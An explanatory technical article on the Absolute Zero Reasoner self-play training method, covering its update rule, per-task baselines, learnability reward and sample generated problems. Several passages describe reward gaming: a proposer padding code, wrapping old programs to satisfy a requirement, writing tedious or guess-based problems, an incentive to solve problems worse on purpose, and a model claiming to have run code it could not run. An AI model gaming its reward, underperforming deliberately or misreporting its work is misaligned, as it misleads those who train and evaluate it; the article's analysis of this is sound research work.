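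That stage can last a long time, as it did in Wingard's replication. She and two teammates tried to reproduce AZR in about five days for a course's final project. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python programs with one narrow family of problems about prime numbers. The solver often failed because it got the format wrong. The proposer's reward stayed negative until about step 180 of 200, when the model learned to format its proposals, and then rose only to zero.

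Zero means the problems were now valid but the solver always succeeded or always failed on them. The solver was still making formatting errors, so it probably failed many problems it could have worked out, which would make them look impossible. The team's main measure, accuracy on a separate set of problems, rose by about 10 percentage points over the run but dipped when the proposals became valid. Wingard suspects that learning to format proposals temporarily hurt the solver. This was one short run on a much narrower task, so it is weak evidence about how well the full method works. But it shows that the loop can spend most of its time on formatting before the learnability reward has any effect.

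### Turning rewards into an update

Whether a response should become more or less likely depends on how its reward compares with other rewards. A reward of 0.25 might be the best in the batch, in which case the model should write more responses like it, or the worst, in which case it should write fewer. The training program therefore subtracts a *baseline*, a typical reward, from the response's reward to get its *advantage*. The simplest baseline is the average reward in the batch, according to *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

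AZR makes the adjustment with the objective from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method. For a prompt $q$ and a response $o$ of $|o|$ tokens with advantage $A$, training tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\Big(s_t A,\;\text{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\Big),\qquad s_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

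The ratio $s_t$ is the new model's probability of writing token $t$ divided by that of the model that wrote the response. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio increases the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number, because the clip removes any further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio increases the objective only down to $1-\epsilon$. Clipping keeps the program from changing the model too much based on one batch.

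In AZR, the clip probably does nothing. It matters when the program makes several updates from one batch, because after the first update the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses. hjkim00's copy of the code puts all 384 responses into a single update, and the paper's settings allow only one pass over each batch. So the program calculates the update while the old and new models are still identical and every ratio is 1, apart from tiny numerical differences. The direction of the update is then simply

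$$\frac{1}{384}\sum_{j=1}^{384} A_j\,\frac{1}{|o_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_j|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{j,t}\mid q_j,o_{j,<t})$$

The program makes each response more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. This is REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step that happened to lead to a correct answer.

The factor $1/|o|$ spreads a fixed amount of credit or blame over the whole response, so each token in a 2,000-token answer gets a tenth as much as each token in a 200-token answer. A long wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token than a short one. The RLHF Book warns that the way of combining tokens matters more than people expect, and implementations vary, so AZR's code may not follow the printed formula here.

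A single update is very small. The learning rate is $10^{-6}$, and the optimiser, AdamW, usually moves each parameter by about that much or less. Even if all 500 steps moved a parameter in the same direction, it would shift by only about 0.0005. Training also gives the model a slight bonus for varying its choice of tokens. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every model, whatever its size. They note that 500 steps is longer than usual for training in the zero setting, but expect little overfitting because the problems keep changing.

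AZR leaves out a common safeguard, the *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward or the objective when the model's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the original model. Without this penalty, AZR doesn't have to keep the frozen copy in memory, and the model can develop ways of reasoning that the base model would rarely have produced. But its writing can also drift away from the base model's, and only the reward, the small learning rate and the limited number of steps restrict how far.

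### Why there are six baselines

AZR's update rule, *Task-Relative REINFORCE++* (TRR++), modifies an existing method, REINFORCE++. The original takes the average and the standard deviation of the rewards across the whole batch, then measures how many standard deviations each reward lies from the average. TRR++ does this separately for each pairing of role and problem type:

$$A_{\text{task,role}}=\frac{r-\mu_{\text{task,role}}}{\sigma_{\text{task,role}}}$$

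With three types and two roles, there are six averages $\mu$ and six standard deviations $\sigma$, each calculated from 64 responses.

A small example shows why one shared baseline would be a problem. Suppose four deduction proposals earn rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and four deduction answers, three of them correct, earn 1, 1, 1 and −0.5. The average of all eight rewards is 0.375, which is higher than any proposal's reward, and the standard deviation is about 0.53. The proposals alone average 0.125 with a standard deviation of 0.125, while the answers average 0.625 with a standard deviation of about 0.65.

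| Responses | Reward | Advantage with a shared baseline | Advantage with separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two better proposals | 0.25 | −0.24 | +1.00 |
| Two worse proposals | 0 | −0.71 | −1.00 |
| Three correct answers | 1 | +1.18 | +0.58 |
| One wrong answer | −0.5 | −1.65 | −1.73 |

With the shared baseline, all four proposals have negative advantages. The update makes even the better two less likely, only because proposals tend to earn less than answers. With separate baselines, the program compares proposals with other proposals and makes the better two more likely.

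A shared average would do less harm over a very large number of samples than it appears to in the table. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which responses are better, and the unwanted pushes tend to cancel. With only 64 proposals of each type in a step, the pushes cancel imperfectly and add noise to the update, so *Absolute Zero* describes the six baselines as a way to reduce variance.

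By dividing by a separate standard deviation, TRR++ gives proposing and solving similar weight in the update, whatever the scale of their rewards. More samples would not remove this effect. In the example, proposal rewards vary much less than answer rewards, so using a separate standard deviation widens the gap between better and worse proposals from 0.47 to 2. The general objective had a coefficient $\lambda$ that weighted solving relative to proposing. The published hyperparameters don't include one, and if AZR multiplied the solver's rewards by $\lambda$, the division would cancel it out.

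For the same reason, the −0.5 for a wrong answer is less of a punishment than it looks. Once the solver formats every response correctly, only two rewards remain, 1 and −0.5. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When every response is well formatted, the update is the same whether a wrong answer earns 0 or −100. The −0.5 reward for a well-formatted wrong answer matters only while some responses still have formatting errors. It puts that answer a quarter of the way from a formatting error to a correct answer, whereas a reward of 0 would put it halfway.

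Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose 63 of 64 proposals earn 0, and one earns 0.125 because the solver failed once in eight attempts. That proposal is barely better than the others, yet its advantage is $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.9. Its advantage would be the same if it had earned 0.875. When useful problems are rare, AZR therefore strongly reinforces any problem that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails, regardless of how often it fails.

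The experiments that remove parts of AZR one at a time do not include a version with a single baseline, so the case for TRR++ rests on reasoning rather than a measured improvement.

### A baseline for every question

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method for training reasoning models, gives every question its own baseline. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares those answers only with each other. *Absolute Zero* places TRR++ between GRPO and REINFORCE++, which uses a single baseline.

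The difference matters when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose the solver solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. By the formula above, GRPO gives a correct answer an advantage of 0.38 on the easy problem and 2.65 on the hard one. TRR++ puts both problems into the same pool of 64. If half of the answers in the pool are correct, every correct answer gets an advantage of 1, however hard the problem was.

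TRR++ therefore gives the solver as much credit for solving an easy problem as for solving a hard one. If the solver gets a problem right every time, it learns nothing from those answers under GRPO because they all earn the same reward, while TRR++ still reinforces the sampled answer. AZR's preference for harder problems comes from the proposer's reward, not from the solver's update.

AZR can't apply GRPO directly to its training batch, because GRPO compares several answers to the same problem and the batch contains only one answer to each. But AZR has already generated eight other attempts at every new problem, and their success rate would make a reasonable baseline for the answer it trains on, without generating more text. AZR could also train on all eight attempts, but the update would take more computation, with up to 1,536 solver answers instead of 192, and the old problems that fill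 gaps in the batch would still need fresh attempts. As published, AZR uses the eight attempts to reward the proposer and leaves them out of the solver's update.

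## How does the reward keep the problems learnable?

For a success rate $\bar r$ over the solver's eight attempts, the learnability reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\[2pt] 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

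The special case for problems the solver always gets right changes nothing, because 1 minus a success rate of 1 is already 0. Without the special case for problems the solver never gets right, impossible problems would receive the highest reward, 1, and the proposer would learn to write them.

*Absolute Zero* says that the formula gives the highest reward to "tasks of moderate difficulty, where the solver occasionally succeeds". This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the reward is highest for a problem the solver solves only once and falls to 0.5 for one it solves half the time.

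### The difficulty that pays best

Each attempt at a proposed problem has some chance $p$ of being right, so the number of successes in eight attempts is random, and the proposer can't guarantee exactly one. Over many proposals, training responds to the average reward for problems with a given $p$.

To find that average, ignore the special cases for a moment. The average success rate is $p$, so the average of $1-\bar r$ is $1-p$. But this counts a reward of 1 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^8$, and AZR pays nothing in that case. Subtracting it gives

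$$E(p)=(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

The slope of this curve is $-1+8(1-p)^7$, which is zero when $1-p=8^{-1/7}\approx0.743$. The average reward therefore peaks at about $p=0.26$, where it is 0.65.

| True chance of success, $p$ | Chance that all 8 attempts fail | Average reward | $p(1-p)$, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
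| 0.26 | 9% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | under 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | practically 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A proposer that aimed for one success in eight ($p=0.125$) would earn an average reward of only 0.53, because the solver would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, leaving the proposer with nothing. The average reward is highest at roughly one success in four. "Occasionally succeeds" is therefore a fair description of what AZR rewards most, but "moderate difficulty" is less accurate. A problem that the solver gets right one time in ten earns almost as much as one it gets right half the time, and nearly five times as much as one it gets right nine times in ten.

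The peak also depends on the number of attempts. With $n$ attempts it lies at $p=1-n^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is 0.50 for two attempts, 0.37 for four, 0.17 for sixteen and 0.06 for sixty-four. (With two attempts, the average reward is exactly $p(1-p)$.) More attempts give a more accurate estimate of the success rate, but they also make it safer for the proposer to write very hard problems, because a rare success is more likely to show up. The choice of eight attempts therefore sets both the target difficulty and the precision of the estimate, and *Absolute Zero* reports no runs with another number.

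### Where the solver learns fastest

Several analyses of RLVR conclude that the best difficulty is a success rate of one half. They usually derive the quantity $p(1-p)$, or some power of it, where $p$ is the success rate. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains that a model needs both correct behaviour to reinforce, which $p$ measures, and room to improve, which $1-p$ measures. AZR's formula keeps $1-p$ but replaces $p$ with a cut-off that gives no reward when the success rate is zero.

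A toy calculation shows how the product arises. Suppose a single adjustable number $u$ sets the solver's chance $p$ of solving a problem, through the S-shaped curve $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$. A training step changes $u$ in proportion to the slope, and the resulting change in $p$ is the change in $u$ times the slope, so the step raises $p$ in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which leaves $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same expression for GRPO. AZR divides by one standard deviation for a whole pool of problems, so the exponent stays at 2. Both expressions are largest at $p=1/2$.

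The reward also discourages problems that would give noisy updates. GRPO learns nothing from a question when all $G$ attempts at it get the same result. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With eight attempts, this is also the chance that AZR's proposer earns nothing, because its reward is zero for exactly the problems that would be useless under GRPO. AZR's own update doesn't compare attempts at the same question, but it has a similar weakness. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that updates become mostly noise as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, and extends the result to REINFORCE++, on which AZR's update rule is based.

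AZR's reward matches these results fairly well for easy problems but poorly for hard ones. A problem that the solver gets right nine times in ten earns 15% of the maximum average reward and, in the toy model, produces 13% of the largest possible step. A problem that it gets right one time in ten also produces 13% of the largest step, but earns 72% of the maximum average reward.

This may not be a mistake. The toy model treats each problem in isolation and covers only the next step, whereas a hard problem may require a skill that helps with many others. The evidence so far doesn't favour a target of 50% either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested AZR with a reward that peaks at 50%, and validation accuracy ended 2% lower.

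### How difficulty follows the solver

The reward for proposing a given kind of problem falls as the solver gets better at it. AZR has no set difficulty level or schedule for raising it. Suppose that early in training the solver gets problems like the digit-sum one right 25% of the time. The proposer receives an average reward of 0.65 for these problems and learns to write more of them. As practice raises the solver's success rate to 60%, the average reward falls to 0.40. At 95% it is 0.05, and the proposer would get a higher reward for almost any valid problem that the solver still finds difficult.

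AZR compares each proposal's reward with the rewards of other proposals of the same type in the batch, so a reward's relative size matters more than its absolute size. This has a side effect early in training. Suppose 12 of 64 proposals are invalid and earn −1, half of the valid ones earn 0, and the other half earn 0.5. The table compares this batch with one in which every proposal is valid.

| Proposal | Reward | Advantage when 12 of 64 are invalid | Advantage when all are valid |
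|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | −1 | −1.89 | – |
| Valid, but always or never solved | 0 | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| Solved in half of the attempts | 0.5 | +0.90 | +1.00 |

When many proposals are invalid, a valid but useless problem earns a reward close to the batch average, so training hardly discourages it. Training discourages such problems more strongly as the proposer stops making basic errors.

Chae and colleagues found some direct evidence that the problems get harder. They took 800 deduction problems from different points in a training run and had both the trained 7-billion-parameter model and its base model attempt each one eight times. The later problems were harder and drew longer responses. Because the same two models attempted early and late problems, changes in the solver can't explain the difference. The test doesn't show whether the harder problems were also better to learn from.

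Zhao and colleagues describe the relation between the two roles as mildly adversarial. In their training curves, one role's reward often fell when the other's rose. The arithmetic makes this almost inevitable. If we count the solver's success rate as its earnings and leave out the formatting penalties, the two roles together earn

$$\bar r+(1-\bar r)=1$$

on every problem that the solver gets right at least once. Whatever one gains, the other loses. But when all eight attempts fail, both earn nothing, so both do better if the proposer keeps its problems solvable. This is the cooperative part. (Zhao and colleagues call it a penalty for unsolvable problems. The reward itself is 0, not negative, but it becomes a penalty whenever the batch average is higher.)

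Because one model both proposes and solves the problems, the general objective in principle allows it to earn more reward by deliberately solving them less well. The proposer's reward in that objective depends on how well the solver does, and for any problem with a success rate above 0.26, making the solver slightly worse would raise the average reward. A method that followed the whole objective would therefore push the solver partly towards failure. AZR avoids this by treating each measured reward as a fixed score for the proposal and leaving the eight attempts used to measure it out of the update.

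The proposer can also help the solver through comments in the code. Zhao and colleagues noticed that comments sometimes described what a program did, so they deleted the comments to make the problems harder, but performance dropped significantly. They suspect that the comments worked as hints, turning some impossible problems into ones the solver could occasionally get right and so learn from. Under AZR's reward, such a hint also increases the proposer's reward, because the solver now succeeds a few times on a problem it would otherwise always fail.

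### Hard problems that teach little

The success rate is only a proxy for how much the model would learn from a problem, and it's easy to think of problems where it would be a poor estimate.

Some problems are hard because they are tedious. Suppose the solver traces a loop by hand and makes a slip in 1% of the rounds. Its chance of getting through $n$ rounds correctly is $0.99^n$, which reaches 0.26 at about 135 rounds. A proposer could collect the maximum average reward by writing a dull loop of that length. If practice halved the solver's rate of slips, about 270 rounds would restore the reward. The difficulty would keep rising with the solver's ability, just as intended, but the solver would be learning little except to be careful. (Careful tracking does have some value, and the limit on response length would eventually stop the loops from growing.)

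Other problems are hard because the solver has to guess. If it must guess which of four equally likely outputs a program returns, its chance of being right is 0.25 and the proposer's average reward is 0.65, practically the maximum. If it guesses between True and False, the average reward is 0.50. The earlier program that joins three words in an unpredictable order would earn the proposer an average of 0.60 if it passed the determinism test, even though the solver could learn nothing from it. The proposer gets the same reward whether the solver is right a quarter of the time because it has partly mastered the reasoning or because it guesses luckily.

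The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write practice theorems and another to prove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one version of the experiment, the reward for writing a theorem depended only on the prover's success rate. The reward was 1 minus that rate, except that it was 0 if every attempt failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. This formula is close to AZR's. Over the run, the theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% of them eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", only one of which needs to be proved. These theorems did not help the prover with the problems it was meant to solve.

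Bailey and colleagues prevented this by having a copy of the original model also score each theorem for relevance and clarity. They say they saw the decline only because they trained for longer than earlier projects, so AZR's 500 steps may be too few to show it. Unlike AZR, their system has a fixed list of target theorems, which makes it easier to tell when a practice problem is irrelevant. But AZR's proposer has much the same incentive, and Zhao and colleagues found that it often made code look more convoluted than its function required.

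It helps to write down what the success rate leaves out. *CompassPlay* (2026) measures the value of a problem $x$ by how much one small training step on it would reduce the model's errors on a set of reference problems. If $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a measure of those errors, $g(x)$ is the gradient for the practice problem and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient for the reference set, then a step of size $\eta$ gives

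$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-L_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta\, g(x))\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$$

The product on the right depends on the lengths of the two gradients and on the angle between them. A quantity such as $p(1-p)$ is related to how far a problem will move the model, but not to the direction. Two problems with the same success rate can therefore earn the same reward even if one moves the model towards the skills that matter and the other moves it in an unrelated direction. In the AZR set-up, replacing the learnability reward with one based on the angle raised average scores by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics, though the new reward needed 32 outside mathematics problems as a reference.

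The most faithful way to measure how learnable problems are would be to train a copy of the solver on some of them and see how much it improves, as a method called SOAR does. *CompassPlay* rebuilt SOAR and found that it used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while training with AZR's reward used 71 for 200 steps, so SOAR needed about 15 times as many GPU-hours per step. AZR's reward is a crude substitute for this measurement, but it also needs no outside problems.

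### What happens to problems that earn nothing

Once most proposals are valid, a reward of 0 makes the proposer less likely to write similar problems in future. A valid problem that earns 0 can still enter the buffer and the solver's training in the same step, even if all eight attempts at it have just succeeded or all eight have failed.

If a problem is impossible for the current solver, every answer earns the same negative advantage. Training makes whichever answer the solver produced less likely, without indicating what would have been better. Averaged over all the answers the solver might have given, these changes cancel out. The same is true of a problem the solver can't get wrong, except that every answer earns the same positive advantage. Problems at both extremes therefore take up places in the batch and contribute only noise. If they made up half of the solver's 192 problems, only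 the other 96 could contribute useful learning in that step.

AZR could remove these problems using the success rates it already has. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) does this with a model that writes optimisation problems as short stories and then has to recover the mathematics. It keeps only the problems that the model solves at least once and fails at least once in eight attempts.

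In AZR, a filter would leave more gaps in the batch to fill with old problems, for which AZR has no up-to-date success rates. It could also discard solvable problems as impossible, since a solver with a 5% chance of success on a problem would fail all eight attempts about two times in three. If every problem is stored, one that the solver fails eight times at step 50 may still be useful at step 300, although AZR brings it back only if a random draw picks it.

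The validity tests are the only real filter in AZR, and they may do more for stability than the learnability reward does. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of the two separately in a Python loop modelled on AZR that used only output-prediction problems. In some runs, a problem entered training only if its program executed and gave the same output twice, while in others any readable proposal could enter. They also varied the rewards for both roles, and some versions used the model's own answers instead of Python's.

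The starting model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. With the validity test, all three reward combinations the team tried raised this to between 67% and 71%. Without the test, all four combinations ended below 1%. Even when Python supplied the correct answers for both roles, the proposer increasingly proposed programs whose output depended on the random ordering of hash values, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects.

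One would expect that drift from a reward for difficulty. The proposer in Pu and colleagues' experiment earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, and the solver can't reliably predict an ambiguous output. As printed, their formula makes no exception for impossible problems, yet training remained stable as long as the validity test was in place. So AZR's rule of giving zero reward for impossible problems may not be what prevents a collapse. The rule could still affect how much the solver learns, which this experiment wasn't designed to measure.

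### Extra rewards for complexity and variety

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer directly for qualities they thought good problems should have. For complexity, they used two standard measures from software engineering. The Halstead measure is based on counts of the operators and operands in a program, and the other is a score for how easy the code is to maintain.

The researchers also tried two other rewards to encourage variety. One was the average edit distance between the new program and the examples in the proposer's prompt, which measures how much one program must change to become another. The other rewarded surprise and equaled 1 minus the share of past problems with the same input or output. For instance, if 30% of earlier answers were True, another problem with the answer True would earn 0.7.

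The researchers combined these bonuses $b_i$ with the learnability reward $L$ in four ways. To see how the choices differ, we can use invented numbers to compare an impossible problem that looks very original ($L=0$, with two bonuses of 0.9) with a learnable but ordinary one ($L=0.65$, with two bonuses of 0.3).

| Combination | Impossible but original | Learnable but ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| $L+\sum b_i$ | 1.80 | 1.25 |
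| $L\times\sum b_i$ | 0 | 0.39 |
| $L\times\prod b_i$ | 0 | 0.06 |
| $L+\prod b_i$ | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Multiplying by $L$ still gives an impossible problem zero reward. Adding the bonuses can reward a problem that nobody can solve, if it is elaborate or unusual enough. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that the simple sum in the first row gave the most stable training, possibly because its rewards varied less.

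The variety rewards made no significant difference to AZR's performance, and Zhao and colleagues list the complexity rewards among the ideas that were not particularly helpful. One likely reason is that complexity and variety rose during ordinary training anyway, so the bonuses rewarded something the proposer was already doing. Another is that the proposer's reward may have limited influence at this scale, since leaving the proposer untrained lowered the overall average by only 1.4 points.

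The team also tried to build up difficulty without changing the reward. In about half of the deduction and abduction proposals, they required the new program $f$ to use one to three earlier programs, hoping each generation would be harder than the last. This made no significant difference either. The model often wrote an $f$ that simply called an old program $g$ and returned its result, which satisfied the requirement without making the problem harder.

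## What problems did the model come up with?

Most of the problems printed in *Absolute Zero* look like exercises from a programming course. The paper also mentions programs that manipulate strings, programs that use *dynamic programming* (solving a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones), and practical calculations such as Heron's formula. The formula gives the area of a triangle with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $s$ is half their sum:

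$$\sqrt{s(s-a)(s-b)(s-c)}$$

A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has $s=6$ and an area of $\sqrt{6\cdot3\cdot2\cdot1}=6$. Finding the area from the sides is a deduction problem and takes only arithmetic. The abduction version is harder, because the solver gets the area and has to find three sides that produce it.

A full run can produce up to 64,000 programs. The paper includes fewer than ten, all chosen by the researchers, so these examples show what the model can write but may not be typical.

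### A search through running totals

The example given the most space is an abduction problem. Its program takes a list of numbers and a target. It adds up the list from left to right, keeps every running total, and looks for two totals that differ by the target. When it finds such a pair, it returns the earlier total. For the list [3, 4, 1] and a target of 5, the totals are 3, 7 and 8, so the program returns 3 because 8 − 3 = 5.

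The difference between two running totals is the sum of the numbers between them, so the program is in effect searching for consecutive numbers that add up to the target. It can't find a stretch that starts with the first number, because it leaves out the total of 0 from before the list begins, which a textbook version would include. The problem is still valid, because Python runs the program as written.

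The solver sees the program and the output, 1, and has to find a list and a target that produce it. It first tries the list [1, 2] with a target of 1. The totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2, so there is no match. The list [1, 0] also fails, because its totals, 1 and 1, differ by 0. After a few more failures, the solver concludes that simple examples don't work and tries [2, −1, 1], again with a target of 1. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1, so the program returns 1.

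A simple example would have worked, since the solver's first list was correct with a target of 2 instead of 1. Working backwards would have shown this quickly, because the program returns 1 if the list starts with 1 and the next number equals the target. The solver instead found its answer by guessing and tracing, which earns the same reward. This may also be useful practice, since every failed guess is a small deduction exercise.

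### Familiar exercises

One of the deduction problems asks for the length of the longest stretch of a list with at most $k$ different values. For the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1] and $k=2$, the answer is 4, from the first four numbers. The program extends a window to the right one number at a time and drops numbers from the left whenever the window contains more than $k$ different values. The solver traced all seven steps correctly.

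This is a well-known interview question, usually asked about the letters in a word. The program works on numbers, but its variables still have names such as `char_freq` and `end_char`, so the model probably adapted it from a version about text it saw in pretraining. The program in another deduction problem finds pairs of numbers with a given product, a small change to an equally common exercise about pairs with a given sum.

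The printed induction proposal uses the program that replaces each number from 0 to 4 according to a table and adds up the results. The proposer had to choose ten inputs, and it used only lists of those five numbers (any other number would crash the program). It also worked out all ten outputs correctly itself, although Python would have computed them anyway, so proposing an induction problem can involve some deduction too.

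The model's choice of inputs was less impressive. The prompt calls for diverse outputs, yet three of the ten inputs give 7 and two give 10. The two that give 10 contain the same five numbers in a different order. The table only reshuffles the numbers 0 to 4, so a program that added up the original numbers without replacing any would also return 10 for both. Both are among the five hidden input-output pairs, so only the other three could expose this mistake.

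### What the prompts ask for

The proposer's instructions guide its choice of subjects. For deduction and abduction, they call for a program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning" and describe the result as "an I.Q. test" for a "test subject". The program must track changing values through several transformations and finish within 10 seconds.

The instructions then suggest ways to make it difficult. They list data structures such as trees, heaps, stacks, queues and graphs, and techniques such as dynamic programming, recursion (a function that calls itself) and backtracking (trying an option and undoing it if it fails). The induction prompt asks for inputs that cover the program's whole range and a problem that is challenging but not impossible.

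The dynamic programming problems are therefore weak evidence that the model explores widely, because people had named the topic. Heron's formula is better evidence, since geometry isn't on the list. The printed plans also follow the instructions closely. One deduction plan repeats the requirements almost word for word, including "state tracking across multiple data transformations".

The phrase "zero data" has to be read with this in mind:

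| Ingredient | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Practice problems | The model |
| Correct answers | Python |
| Worked solutions to imitate | Nobody |
| Knowledge of language, mathematics and programming | Pretraining, largely on human writing and code |
| The three problem types and the prompts | The researchers |
| Validity tests, rewards and training settings | The researchers |
| The first example, the identity function | The researchers |

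"Zero data" means using no collections of problems, answers or solutions from people or from a stronger model. This saves work, but people still decide what counts as a problem and describe what a good one looks like.

Pretraining may contribute more than it seems to. The researchers tested a trained 14-billion-parameter model on the Sum and Product puzzle, in which one person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and each learns from what the other can't work out. They wrote a program that returns True only for the right pair and asked the model for an input that would make it return True. The model correctly answered 4 and 13.

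The model's explanation goes through the program's conditions and then states that the pair emerges "after detailed analysis or by running the code with different values". The model couldn't run code, and its response doesn't include the analysis. The puzzle is famous, and its published answer is 4 and 13, so the model may have remembered it. *Absolute Zero* gives the response too much credit by presenting it as an example of analysing constraints and verifying a candidate.

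Other developers have used much more outside material to get varied problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, found that repeatedly asking a model for programming problems tends to produce similar ones. The developers therefore built each request from a random programming concept, a piece of real-world code and a set of options, including difficulty and one of 90 application areas. This produced 259 million tasks. Even tasks built from the same concept shared on average only 1% of their five-word sequences.

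AZR can't use real-world code and still count as a zero-data method. For variety, it relies on six of its own earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

### How the problems changed during training

Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures of how complicated the proposed programs were and two of how varied the problems were. All four rose during training, although the reward included none of them.

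For complexity, they used the following measures:

- *Cognitive complexity*, calculated with a tool called ComplexiPy, estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. It adds a point for each loop or branch, plus extra points for those inside other loops or branches. The digit-sum program has one loop and scores 1.
- The *Halstead measure* is the one that the researchers also tried as a reward. Its best-known version is the volume, $N\log_2\eta$, where $N$ is the total count of operators and operands and $\eta$ is the number of different ones. Long programs with many different symbols score highest.

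For variety, they compared both programs and answers:

- *Syntax-tree edit distance* compares the structure of programs. Python can turn any program into a tree, in which a loop, for instance, is a branch with its contents beneath it. The distance $d$ between two trees is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The researchers averaged it over the $K$ example programs in the proposer's prompt (six in AZR):

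$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(T_p,\,T_{p_k})$$

- *Answer diversity*, like the surprise bonus described earlier, is 1 minus the share of earlier problems with the same answer.

These measures can rise without the problems becoming more varied in any useful sense. A tree with 150 parts needs at least 50 changes to match one with 100, so unless the researchers corrected for size, the distance tends to grow when programs get longer. The distance also compares a program only with the six examples in the prompt, and a program that differs from those may still closely resemble hundreds of others in the buffer. Answer diversity would count an answer as completely new even when the problem is practically the same. For example, the matrix program described below returns a different list of numbers when its input has 21 elements instead of 20.

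It also isn't clear why the measures rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly optimises for these qualities. The learnability reward could cause this, because complicated programs are often harder to trace. But the model is also prompted to write difficult, original problems, so training may have made it better at following that instruction. The examples in the prompt could also have contributed, since they come from a buffer that fills with more complicated programs. Tracking the same measures with an untrained proposer would help separate these causes.

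Chae and colleagues measured a different kind of variety in their own AZR runs. They tracked *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when one choice dominates. Overall entropy fell during training, so the model's writing became more predictable, though entropy stayed higher for proposing than for solving. This is compatible with the rise Zhao and colleagues found, because a model can become very consistent at writing long, complicated programs.

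### Complicated code and hard problems

In induction problems, the solver writes its own version of each of the proposer's programs, so comparing the two can test whether the proposer's programs are more complicated than necessary. Zhao and colleagues compared the cognitive complexity of each pair and found that the proposer's version scored 0.27 points higher on average.

The gap is small, about one unnecessary branch in every four programs, since a single `if` outside any loop is worth 1 point. The paper doesn't report the spread, so a few very convoluted programs could account for much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the proposer often makes code look more convoluted, while the solver writes more efficient versions. "Simpler" would be safer than "more efficient", because the measure doesn't include running speed.

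The problem whose input is "cookie" contains obvious padding. Its program returns True if a word starts with "code". Otherwise, it checks whether the word is shorter than "code" but returns False either way. A program that just compared the first four letters would score 0 instead of 2.

The matrix problem is a more extreme case. The proposer planned a task with "deep algorithmic reasoning", again borrowing from the prompt. The program's comments describe a hill-climbing pattern and then a transformation that might involve factorials or prime numbers, but the code leaves every element unchanged "for demonstration". The rest of the code uses only the length of the input list to fill a square grid with numbers.

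The printed output has 16 numbers, so the grid is 4 by 4. For a grid of that size, the second number is always the list's length minus 9. That number is 11 in the output, so the list has 20 elements. The program's loops and branches don't depend on the list's contents, so any list of that length works.

The next table sets the printed programs beside the work they require. The scores are approximate, counted by hand from the usual rules.

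| Program | Cognitive complexity | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the word start with "code"? | 2 | Compare four letters |
| Pairs with a given product | 6 | Check ten products |
| Longest stretch with at most $k$ values | 8 | Update a set of counts through seven steps |
| Matrix reconstruction | 16 | Work out the length of a list |

Very simple code can also pose a very hard problem. A program that multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1 needs hardly any branches, but if its output is the product of two enormous primes, nobody knows a practical way to recover the input on an ordinary computer. These measures describe only the code, while the depth of a problem depends on what the solver has to discover.

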